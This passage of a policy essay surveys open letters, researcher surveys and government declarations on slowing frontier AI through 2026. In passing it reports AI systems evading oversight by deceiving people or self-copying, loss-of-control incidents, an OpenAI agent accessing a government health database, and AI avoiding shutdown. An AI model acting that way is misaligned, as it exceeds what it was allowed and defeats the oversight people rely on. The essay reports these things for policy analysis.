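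The share for Google DeepMind is probably too high, because some of the signatories work in other parts of Google. Without Anthropic, the combined share falls to 2.7%. As with the Oregon Petition, people who didn't sign weren't necessarily opposed, and many of the companies' employees are recruiters, salespeople and lawyers.

Support was stronger among senior researchers. The chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta's AI division and Thinking Machines all signed, as did Dario Amodei and several of Anthropic's other co-founders. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence, also signed. Mowshowitz noted that Musk's company was conspicuously absent. The signatures suggest that much of the scientific leadership of the American companies wants the option to slow down, but they don't show that most of the workforce does.

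### Washington's response

A few politicians responded warmly. Josh Gottheimer, a congressman from New Jersey, endorsed the statement on 4 August. In his press release, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), he went further than the signatories and called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road". In September, lawmakers in the New York State Assembly (2026) asked frontier developers to negotiate a pacing framework among themselves that third parties could verify. They said that the framework was not meant to replace government action, but that AI was likely to move faster than governments could.

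But the signatories had addressed the federal government, and President Trump's remarks have been discouraging. On 12 September Amodei called for an actual slowdown, and The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed. Stanciuc's *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026) reports that Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the concerns and said that whoever wins with AI wins. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that he dismissed international control of AI as a "globalist scheme" at the UN that month.

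Trump was responding to the executives' call and to proposals for world governance, both of which go well beyond what the employees requested. An American government could reject both and still pay for research on verification. But a president who told the UN, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in", is unlikely to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing.

The July statement also shouldn't be interpreted as including Amodei's later call. By September, the heads of three leading companies had publicly moved from the third proposition towards the fourth, but the other 1,300 or so signatories had not signed anything that committed them to do the same.

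### Prominent researchers who disagree

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio but disagrees with them about how dangerous AI is. He was Meta's chief AI scientist until the end of 2025, when he left to start his own company. In April 2023 he and Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's first deep-learning research team, held an online discussion to explain why they opposed the six-month pause. In 2024 LeCun told the *Wall Street Journal* that fears of an existential threat from AI were "complete B.S."

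LeCun's main reason is that he doesn't think scaling will give language models human-level intelligence, because they lack a proper understanding of the physical world and can't plan well. In talks in 2023 he supported this with an argument about errors. A language model writes one small piece of text at a time. If each piece has a chance *e* of taking the answer irretrievably off course, the chance that an answer of *n* pieces stays on course is (1 − *e*)^*n*. If *e* is one in a thousand, that chance is 37% for 1,000 pieces and 0.005% for 10,000.

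The argument assumes that the model can't notice and correct its mistakes. Reasoning models often can, and the time horizons of public models now reach 27 hours, so the calculation has been a poor guide to what these systems can do. LeCun could still be right that they lack some ability needed for human-level intelligence, but this is less reassuring now that they do so much AI research.

Ng makes a different argument, which doesn't depend on how capable AI becomes. He would regulate applications rather than the underlying technology. He compares AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and thinks it would make little sense to hold the motor's manufacturer responsible for both. He has also accused large companies of encouraging fears of extinction to bring about burdensome licensing that would shut out competitors, especially those that release their models openly.

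The analogy works well for a model that a hospital or bank adapts to its own purposes, but less well for the Hugging Face incident, which happened while OpenAI was still testing its models. Nobody had yet turned them into an application that a regulator could inspect.

LeCun and Ng signed a joint statement on safety and openness that Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published in October 2023. Its signatories accepted that people could misuse openly available models but thought secrecy was worse, because outside researchers find problems that companies miss. Another letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, is dated 24 July 2026, four days before the employees' statement. Willison reports that Microsoft organised it and that 235 companies signed, including Nvidia and Amazon. The companies argued that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure,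 since someone can steal or misuse a closed model too.

OpenAI signed the open-weights letter and endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*. The two positions are compatible while open models stay some way behind the frontier, but they would be much harder to reconcile if a model that governments wanted to restrain were already on thousands of private computers.

Some critics reject the case that the best-known declarations make for binding rules, but are not against such rules. In March 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two others who had written a well-known paper with them on the dangers of large language models criticised the pause letter for dwelling on imaginary future minds. They wanted laws requiring companies to be transparent about the systems already harming people. In July 2023 more than 1,300 people signed a letter from BCS, the British professional body for computing, which said that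 AI was not an existential threat to humanity but also asked for "fully resourced regulation".

### Commercial interest and personal cost

The charge that company staff sign out of self-interest should be taken seriously. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI helped shape the wording of *Pacing the Frontier*, which both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed. Slowing everyone down could preserve the leaders' advantage, and restricting open models could remove their cheapest competitors. Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026) reports that the president and his allies dismiss the concerns behind calls for a slowdown as overblown or self-serving.

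This suspicion is reasonable when a company endorses a statement, but it doesn't explain well why an engineer would sign one. Suppose an engineer owns $2 million of shares that would lose a fifth of their value in a slowdown. If one more signature raises the chance of a slowdown by one in 100,000, signing costs the engineer $4 on average. If the slowdown would instead raise the shares' value by a fifth, the engineer gains $4 on average. The decision probably depends much more on the engineer's beliefs, colleagues and boss than on the shares.

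The last of these can make signing expensive. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about AI risks. Six of them were anonymous, including everyone who still worked at OpenAI. One of the others, Daniel Kokotajlo, had been prepared to lose about $1.7 million in shares when he left OpenAI, because keeping them seemed to require a promise not to criticise the company. (OpenAI later said it would not enforce such agreements.)

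Signing in July 2026 was much less risky for most people than in 2024. Anthropic employees who signed were agreeing with their chief executive, so their 533 signatures are weaker evidence than the same number would have been in 2024. Each of the 253 signatures from Google and Meta employees is stronger evidence, because neither company had endorsed the statement when it appeared. Of the first 1,134 signatories, 267 stayed anonymous, which suggests that some still thought signing was risky, though people also avoid publicity for other reasons.

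Jacob Coxon of Anthropic signed in July and resigned in September. He accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). His resignation is better evidence of his sincerity than his signature, but it isn't evidence that he is right.

Commercial interest also can't explain why so many people outside the companies are worried. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and Bengio and Russell are academics. The dissenters have interests too. Nvidia sells more chips when there are more AI developers, and LeCun worked for a company that released its models openly. Ignoring everyone with something to gain would exclude many of the people on both sides who know most about frontier AI.

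### The declarations compared

Senior company staff have mostly signed statements that require little of their employers in the near term. The chief executives signed the extinction statement, which contains no remedy, and the chief scientists signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which postpones any decision to slow down. The signatories of texts that require more are mainly academics, campaigners and members of the public. In the table, "implied" means the proposition follows from the text but is not stated in it, and a dash means the text contains no position on it.

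| Declaration | 1. Serious risks | 2. Binding rules | 3. Ability to slow or halt | 4. Slow, halt or prohibit now | 5. Treaty limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Yes | Yes | Implied | Yes, for six months | – |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| BCS letter, July 2023 | Rejects existential threat | Yes | – | – | – |
| Mozilla statement, October 2023 | Yes | Warns against hasty rules | – | – | – |
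| IDAIS Beijing statement, March 2024 | Yes | Yes | Partly | – | Yes |
| *Science* paper, May 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if worrying capabilities appear | Partly |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, September 2025 | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes, but the limits are undefined |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Yes | Implied | Implied | Yes, for superintelligence | – |
| Open-weights letter, July 2026 | – | Opposes limits on open models | – | – | – |
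| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |

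## What surveys show researchers believe

Surveys are a better guide than open letters to what AI researchers think as a group, because they also include people who disagree with the letters, as long as those people answer. Most researchers who have answered surveys take the risks of advanced AI seriously, but results on slowing AI development differ widely.

### The 2023 survey of AI authors

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of people who had published in the previous year at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. Of those contacted, 2,778 people (15%) took part, and many questions went to a random subset of participants.

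News coverage focused on extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* summed up the headlines as variations on the claim that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. That figure is the median answer from 1,321 people who were asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high numbers. The middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points, so the researchers did not agree on a figure.

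Sixty-eight percent of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones if AI could one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. But 48% of this group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Among those asked about AI safety research, 70% wanted society to give it a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016.

The survey also asked respondents which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them "feel most optimistic for humanity's future", but people quote this question much less often.

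| Preferred rate of progress | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Much faster | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Same as in 2023 | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Much slower | 4.8% |

Respondents had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, which removes the worry that a careful developer would fall behind a careless one. Even so, only 34.7% wanted slower progress, while 38.4% wanted faster progress.

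The same table shows that 61.6% did not want progress to be faster than it was in 2023. Progress has since sped up, at least on Epoch AI's index. Researchers who chose "current speed" in 2023 might therefore favour a slowdown now, though this is speculative because some of them have probably changed their minds.

### How wording changes the answer

Grace and colleagues asked different random groups similar questions to see how much the wording affected the answers. One group estimated the probability that "future AI advances" would cause extinction or disempowerment. Another estimated the probability that the same outcome would result from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".

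| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

These answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction (a terrorist could use AI to design a virus, for example), so extinction from loss of control can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the gap of 3.2 percentage points between the means is more than twice its standard error of about 1.2 points, and the 2022 survey had the same pattern. Perhaps naming a specific cause made the outcome easier to imagine, and so seem more likely.

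Answers to an open question give a very different impression. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked researchers to name their greatest worry about AI, and only 3% named existential risk. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* explains that the team sorted thousands of answers by hand and that subjective judgment shaped the categories. Even so, sorting errors are unlikely to have made a common worry look rare.

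The 3% suggests that extinction is not the first thing most AI researchers think of when they worry about AI. This is consistent with the 2023 results, since someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could easily worry more about misinformation, which 86% of respondents that year thought deserved substantial or extreme concern.

### Three questions about slowing down

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed people about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities in all areas. In its panel report, AAAI (2025), 70% of respondents opposed halting research aimed at AGI until there was a way to fully control such systems. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 475 people took part, 67% of them from academia and 53% from North America.

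This result is strong evidence against a consensus for an immediate halt, at least in early 2025. But the proposed halt would have lasted until engineers could fully control AGI, and they don't fully control most complicated software, so it might never have ended. Some of the 70% might have accepted a halt with an easier condition. The question also covered research, which many respondents do for a living, not only training runs at a few companies.

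In the same survey, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. If they are right, scaling alone is less dangerous than many campaigners think. But a system can be dangerous without being an AGI, and companies' current automated research could find what current approaches lack.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This is the best evidence of a majority for the fourth proposition. Its weight depends on who answered and how they understood "slowing", since almost all of those counted as favouring slowing or stopping could want to go only a little slower.

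It's tempting to read these results as a trend, from 35% in 2023 to more than half in 2026. Opinion may well have moved, particularly after the Hugging Face incident and the chief executives' calls for a slowdown. But a researcher who wanted somewhat slower progress all along could have answered "somewhat slower" in 2023, opposed the halt in 2025 and joined the majority in 2026. Only the same question, put to similar people each time, could show how far opinion has moved. (Among American adults, 64% say AI is developing too fast, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).)

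### Familiarity with safety arguments

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Most (78%) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI system with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. The experts who knew least about such concepts were the least worried.

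Field found that researchers fall into two camps. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes one as seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as seeing it as an uncontrollable agent. This difference helps explain why Yann LeCun puts the probability of doom near zero while Geoffrey Hinton puts it at about 50%.

People who worry about AI often cite Field's result as evidence that sceptics haven't read the arguments. They could be right, but it could also be that people who are already worried read more, or that people who find the arguments silly stop early. Grace and colleagues also found higher estimates of risk among people who had thought more about it, so the correlation is probably real, but its cause is still unclear. An experimenter could test whether reading changes sceptics' views by giving the arguments to a random half of a group of sceptics and comparing the two halves afterwards.

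LeCun is also a reminder that familiarity doesn't always produce worry. He has debated these arguments in public for years and still rejects them.

### Company staff, policy experts and Chinese researchers

Staff at AI companies know the most about unreleased models, but there is little survey evidence about which policies they want. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic staff with American adults and found that 91% of staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. These findings concern capabilities and jobs, so the best evidence of staff views on regulation remains the number of employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

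For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but they disagreed about how to govern it. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. Twenty-five interviews are too few to estimate what share of the whole field agrees about the risk, but a larger sample would probably also disagree about governance.

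The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, asked 350 foreign policy experts what they expected by 2035. It reported in July 2026 that more than 80% expected AI governance to be fragmented and only 5% expected domestic institutions to keep up with AI. The survey measured the experts' forecasts, so those who doubted there would be a treaty may still have wanted one.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), another US think tank, surveyed American national security practitioners. In IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61% put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. This doesn't establish that a majority favors easing off, because the 61% includes people exactly at their threshold and the question wasn't about whether the country should slow down.

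There is much less evidence from China. In April 2023, the Center for Long-term AI in Beijing surveyed 566 people online about the pause letter. More than 90% supported an ethics, safety and governance framework for large models, but only about 27% supported the six-month pause. The participants were not a random sample of Chinese AI researchers, and the survey is now more than three years old. Grace and colleagues found that researchers with first degrees from Asia expected human-level AI sooner than those with first degrees from North America, but that is not evidence of what rules they want. Since a treaty would need China, the lack of data on its researchers' views is a serious gap in the evidence for a global consensus.

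### Who answers

If 15% of researchers answer a survey and 70% of them want more safety research, those who said yes are only 10.5% of everyone contacted. The true share could be anywhere from 10.5% to 95.5%, depending on the people who didn't answer. However, the majority for safety research would disappear only if fewer than about 46% of non-respondents agreed, far below the 70% among respondents. The small lead for faster progress over slower is much more fragile, because a margin of less than one percentage point for slower progress among non-respondents would be enough to erase it.

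Grace and colleagues tried to limit this problem by paying participants and revealing little about the subject in the invitation, so that people with strong views on AI risk would have no extra reason to accept. Only about 10% of respondents had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI, and most demographic groups responded at similar rates. Two funders of AI safety work, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, paid for the survey. Their involvement is a fair reason to check the questions carefully, which anyone can do because the team published them with the anonymised answers.

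In an earlier survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), 524 of the 2,652 conference authors contacted in 2019 took part. They had published less influential work than those who did not respond and were more likely to work at universities. If this is typical, surveys miss some of the company researchers who know frontier models best.

Self-selection can bias results far more when there is no proper sample. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey that asked the audience at a Harvard event a question adapted from the one about AI advances and extinction. Before the event, the median answer was around 50%, ten times the figure for AI researchers. The question was slightly different and the surveys were more than two years apart, but the main reason for the gap is probably that people who go to an event about AI and extinction tend to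 be worried about it.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method with 272 international experts. In this method, participants see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. This can improve the answers, but any final agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the experts had answered independently.

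### Old answers to new questions

Surveys of AI researchers go out of date unusually fast. In 2023, respondents gave AI an even chance of being able to research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper within 19 years. Less than three years later, Anthropic said AI was leading 26% of its research and development. The 2023 forecast now looks much too slow, although leading a share of a company's research isn't the same as writing a good paper alone. Opinions about regulation that depended on such forecasts may also be out of date.

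Later surveys are also out of date by the time they are published. AI Impacts, which ran the 2023 survey, ran another in 2024 and was still preparing the results in October 2025, according to its *FAQ*. The title of the eventual summary, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". METR's time horizons now grow roughly tenfold a year, so a survey published a year after it was conducted records opinions about much weaker models.

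Even a few weeks' difference in timing can affect a survey's results. The survey in IST's *AI and the Future of National Security* ran from 30 April to 15 July 2026. The recent incidents in which people lost control of frontier models all happened after it closed, and the lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, said they would have influenced the results.

### The five propositions

Few surveys ask researchers about binding rules, and the answers depend on whom they ask. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 AI experts in the United States, 56% worried more about the government not going far enough in regulating AI than about it going too far. But in a 2022 survey of researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, only 41% wanted that field regulated. Improve the News described this result more broadly, as the share of researchers who want AI regulated.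 Neither survey asked specifically about rules for frontier developers, so respondents could have been thinking of facial recognition or hiring software.

| Proposition | Most relevant results | State of opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Frontier AI poses serious risks | 58% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes (2023); 78% said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (2025) | Majority |
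| 2. Developers should be under binding rules | 56% of US experts worried more about too little regulation (2024); 41% of language researchers wanted regulation (2022) | Leaning towards regulation in the US; unclear for frontier rules |
| 3. Governments should acquire the ability to slow or halt development | No direct result | Unmeasured |
| 4. Development should be slowed or halted now | 35% wanted slower progress (2023); 70% opposed halting AGI research (2025); more than half favoured slowing or stopping (2026) | Split, perhaps moving towards a slowdown |
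| 5. States should bind themselves by treaty to limits | No direct result | Unmeasured |

The gap on the third proposition would be easy to fill. *Pacing the Frontier* contains a one-sentence request, and whoever runs the next large survey could ask a random sample of researchers whether they support it. The result would show whether most of the field shares the signatories' view or only a worried minority does.

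Researchers' views on a treaty would be harder to measure, because they depend heavily on its terms. A fair question would have to specify the limit, the inspections and whether China had joined. Many researchers who would accept a treaty with good verification would probably reject one without it.

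## What governments have agreed at summits, the G20 and the United Nations

Since November 2023, governments have issued joint texts on AI at AI summits, the G20 (a group of large economies) and the United Nations. None of these texts requires governments to regulate frontier AI developers, and those that both the United States and China accepted require very little.

### Bletchley and Seoul

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, including the United States, China, India, Brazil and Kenya. They wrote that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. No later summit text that both the United States and China supported contains a stronger warning.

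The agreed response was much weaker than the warning. The signatories agreed to identify the risks that concerned them all, study them together and develop their own policies, which they accepted might differ by country. Philip Torr said the world had agreed at Bletchley that it needed action, which is true only in this limited sense.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union were more specific, describing two ways a frontier model could pose a severe risk. It could meaningfully help a non-state actor make chemical or biological weapons, or "evade human oversight", for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers agreed to work on thresholds beyond which the risk would be severe unless mitigated, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit. China, which had signed at Bletchley, did not sign this statement.

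Thresholds of this kind are useful because testers can check them. For example, a chemist can test whether a model helps a novice make a nerve agent, whereas no experiment can show whether a model is "catastrophic".

Sixteen companies made a separate promise in Seoul, and the number later grew to 20. Each would define the level of risk it considered intolerable and publish a framework for staying below it. If a company could not reduce the risk enough, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". This promise is weaker than the fourth proposition (that development should be slowed or halted now) because it is conditional, and each company chooses its own threshold and decides whether it has crossed it. METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks by the end of 2025.

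### Paris and New Delhi

At France's AI Action Summit in February 2025, about 60 countries and organisations, including China, India, Brazil and the African Union's executive, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their work on safety and noted the companies' promises, but did not mention catastrophic harm or include the thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul.

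Britain and the United States refused to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. A British government spokesperson said the text "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not properly address the harder questions of national security. The British government denied that it was following the United States.

The US government published no detailed explanation, but Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit made its attitude clear. Kraus reports that Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety" and warned that restrictions on developing AI would cripple an unusually promising technology. He also attacked European technology laws, which have led to large fines for American companies. He did want international rules, but ones that encouraged the creation of AI technology rather than strangling it.

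The Trump administration did endorse the declaration from the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that 88 countries and international organisations adopted the text, including the United States and China. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91, perhaps because some endorsed it later. Free Press Journal's *AI Impact Summit 2026 88 countries adopt New Delhi Declaration* lists Britain as another supporter.

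The United States supported the declaration but still opposed global governance of AI. Just before the declaration came out, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the summit that "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The United States could still endorse the text because its principles are voluntary, as CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration on inclusive* explains. Safety comes under one of the declaration's seven headings, "secure & trusted AI". The others cover access to AI resources, economic growth, science, social empowerment, skills, and efficient and resilient systems.

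In a little over two years, summit language went from "catastrophic" harm to examples of "severe" risks, and then to general references to security and trust. The stronger language returned in the autumn of 2026, but fewer governments backed it. Leaders of 20 countries launched the Call for Control that September, but neither the United States nor China signed it, and only six governments signed the Paris declaration in November.

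### The General Assembly's resolutions

The UN includes almost every state, so it is the obvious place to look for a global consensus. But General Assembly resolutions on subjects like AI are recommendations, so a government can vote for one without following it.

In March 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted its first major resolution on AI, introduced by the Biden administration, without a vote. Kraus notes that all 193 members, including China, supported it. The resolution asks states not to use AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. Because this request concerns use, a developer could train a model of any size without going against it. That July, the Assembly adopted a Chinese proposal to help developing countries build AI skills and infrastructure, also without a vote.

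In August 2025 the Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325, again by consensus. The resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which would summarise the evidence each year, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others would meet to discuss that evidence.

The consensus ended a month later, when the UN launched the dialogue. The United States was alone in pushing back, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance", and CSIS thought he was sceptical of both voluntary compacts and UN rules. China supported global governance and warned against "a game of the club of wealthy nations".

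The dispute came to a recorded vote in February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel an overreach by the UN. The other 72 member states did not vote, so the 117 votes in favor made up 98% of votes for or against but came from only 61% of the membership. The US government had let the Assembly create the panel six months earlier, but this vote shows that its silence then was poor evidence of support.

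### The scientific panel

The panel's design was a compromise. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that these countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding the panel and a bigger one in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone wanted to protect the panel from technology companies, though four of its members work mainly for large American ones.

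Governments could not agree on detailed principles for the AI panel, so they settled for a vague resolution. As a result, the panel can work much faster than the UN's climate panel, which takes six or seven years to complete each assessment. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that the AI panel's experts finished their first report in three months.

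The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published that preliminary report on 1 July 2026. The panel warned chiefly that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It can also publish short thematic briefs between annual reports, such as the one on the Hugging Face incident. These briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

The AI panel works quickly, but governments can dismiss its findings more easily than the climate panel's. Governments review drafts of the climate panel's reports and approve the summaries, which is slow and increasingly difficult, but a government that has approved a finding can't easily dismiss it later. No government has to approve what the AI panel writes. Its warning is therefore good evidence of what a geographically broad group of experts thinks, but it doesn't show that UN members agree.

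### The Geneva dialogue

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) puts attendance at more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* gives lower figures of more than 3,000 people and 163 countries. On either count it was the most widely attended of these meetings. The United States stayed away or took only a peripheral part. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), Urvashi Aneja and Aarushi Gupta of the research organisation Digital Futures Lab consider this an important political signal.

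The delegates did not negotiate a treaty or a declaration. The two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary of what they had heard. According to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they saw "four areas of emerging convergence":

1. AI has great promise for development, but countries must weigh its opportunities against its risks and build the capacity to use it.
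2. Gaps in computing power, data, skills and infrastructure determine which countries benefit.
3. Developers and governments must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life.
4. No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

None of these areas concerns limits on development, and agreement on the third may be weaker than it looks. An EJIL: Talk! comparison of the written statements found that the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for developing countries, never mentioned human rights, dignity or freedom, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights law. The statements are better evidence of what each government thinks than a chair's account, because a chair who wants a process to continue has good reason to emphasise agreement.

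Aneja and Gupta's main criticism is that the UN lacks the authority to turn the dialogue into enforceable commitments. They also think many of the harms under discussion are already well documented. They want the next dialogue, due in New York in May 2027, to set expectations that include mandatory disclosure and enforceable red lines. The dialogue's defenders could reply that it was never meant to make rules, and that states outside the G7 need somewhere to speak.

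### The Security Council and the leaders' speeches

In September 2026, 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's annual debate raised AI, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). These figures are excellent evidence that concern is growing, but they don't do much to show that governments agree on regulating AI scaling, because the count includes any leader who raised AI, whether to ask for cheaper chips or for a halt.

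On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France called the meeting, arguing that AI makes dangerous expertise in biology, chemistry and hacking easier to get. On the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

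Unlike the General Assembly, the Security Council can bind UN members. But this meeting was a briefing, and either the United States or China could veto any binding decision. Kratsios told the Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

### Countries that want access

Much of the world worries most about having too little access to AI. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026) quotes Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian co-chair in Geneva, as saying that developing countries feared they might never catch up. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes the difficult choice these countries face between closed American systems and Chinese models with open weights. Either would leave them dependent on technology they do not fully control.

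India made access to AI resources the first heading of the New Delhi Declaration, and its government concluded in its 2025 guidelines that the country did not yet need a separate AI law. In its continental strategy, which ministers endorsed in July 2024, the African Union treats AI mainly as a means of development but also covers its risks. Leaders of the BRICS group of emerging economies, at their 2025 summit in Brazil, wanted the UN at the centre of AI governance and more attention to the needs of poorer countries.

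Governments that want access to AI can also want to regulate it. Brazil's Senate passed a bill in December 2024 with stricter duties for riskier systems, and India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed the Seoul ministers' statement on severe risks.

It is less obvious how these governments would respond to a limit on scaling. A limit might suit them, since few countries train models near the frontier and slower progress there would give them time to catch up. But governments might enforce it by controlling who can buy advanced chips, which would look much like rich countries keeping the technology for themselves. A proposal that guaranteed access to existing models would probably have a better chance of winning their support.

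Aneja and Gupta question whether access to AI should be a priority. They argue that the UN treats access as good in itself and pays too little attention to who profits when a "brittle and risky technology" spreads. Governments asking for access could fairly reply that this argument is easier to make in countries that already have access.

### The Chapel Hill statement

The United States hosted a meeting of G20 ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September 2026. On the first day, Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* that the US government would press members not to establish new AI oversight bodies.

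The G20 ministers adopted a consensus statement that gave the Americans much of what they wanted. It called on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies" while still taking part in international discussions. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) lists the statement's six pillars, none of them devoted to safety: innovation policy, opportunity and prosperity, workforce skills, intellectual property, standards, and supply chains.

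The ministers also agreed on *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026). Under these principles, governments should apply their existing rules for each sector and write new ones only for problems those rules can't address. When they evaluate a regulation, they should consider "the opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption". International cooperation should be voluntary.

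This is a reasonable way to regulate most uses of AI. A medicines regulator knows more about drug trials than a new AI agency would, and a hospital that waits two years for a useful diagnostic tool loses patients it could have saved. Kratsios gave the example of delivery drones, which needed new rules because existing aviation rules were not written with them in mind. A supporter of binding rules could make the same argument about frontier AI, since no traditional regulator is responsible for a model that helps design its successor inside a company. The principles would allow each country to adopt such rules.

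US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "all 20 countries" had agreed, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). The G20 has 21 members: 19 countries, the EU and the African Union. The statement is in the name of the ministers "who assembled in Chapel Hill". Consensus is easier to reach when the host chooses who attends, and President Trump had said in November 2025 that he would not invite South Africa to the 2026 G20 summit. This may explain both Lutnick's figure of 20 and the statement's careful wording.

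### Burnham's Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed that G20 members agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which would have quite different priorities. Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. The proposal came a day after the AI Security Institute warned in a letter that capabilities could outpace control. In September, Burnham had already offered Britain as an honest broker for a global deal, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026).

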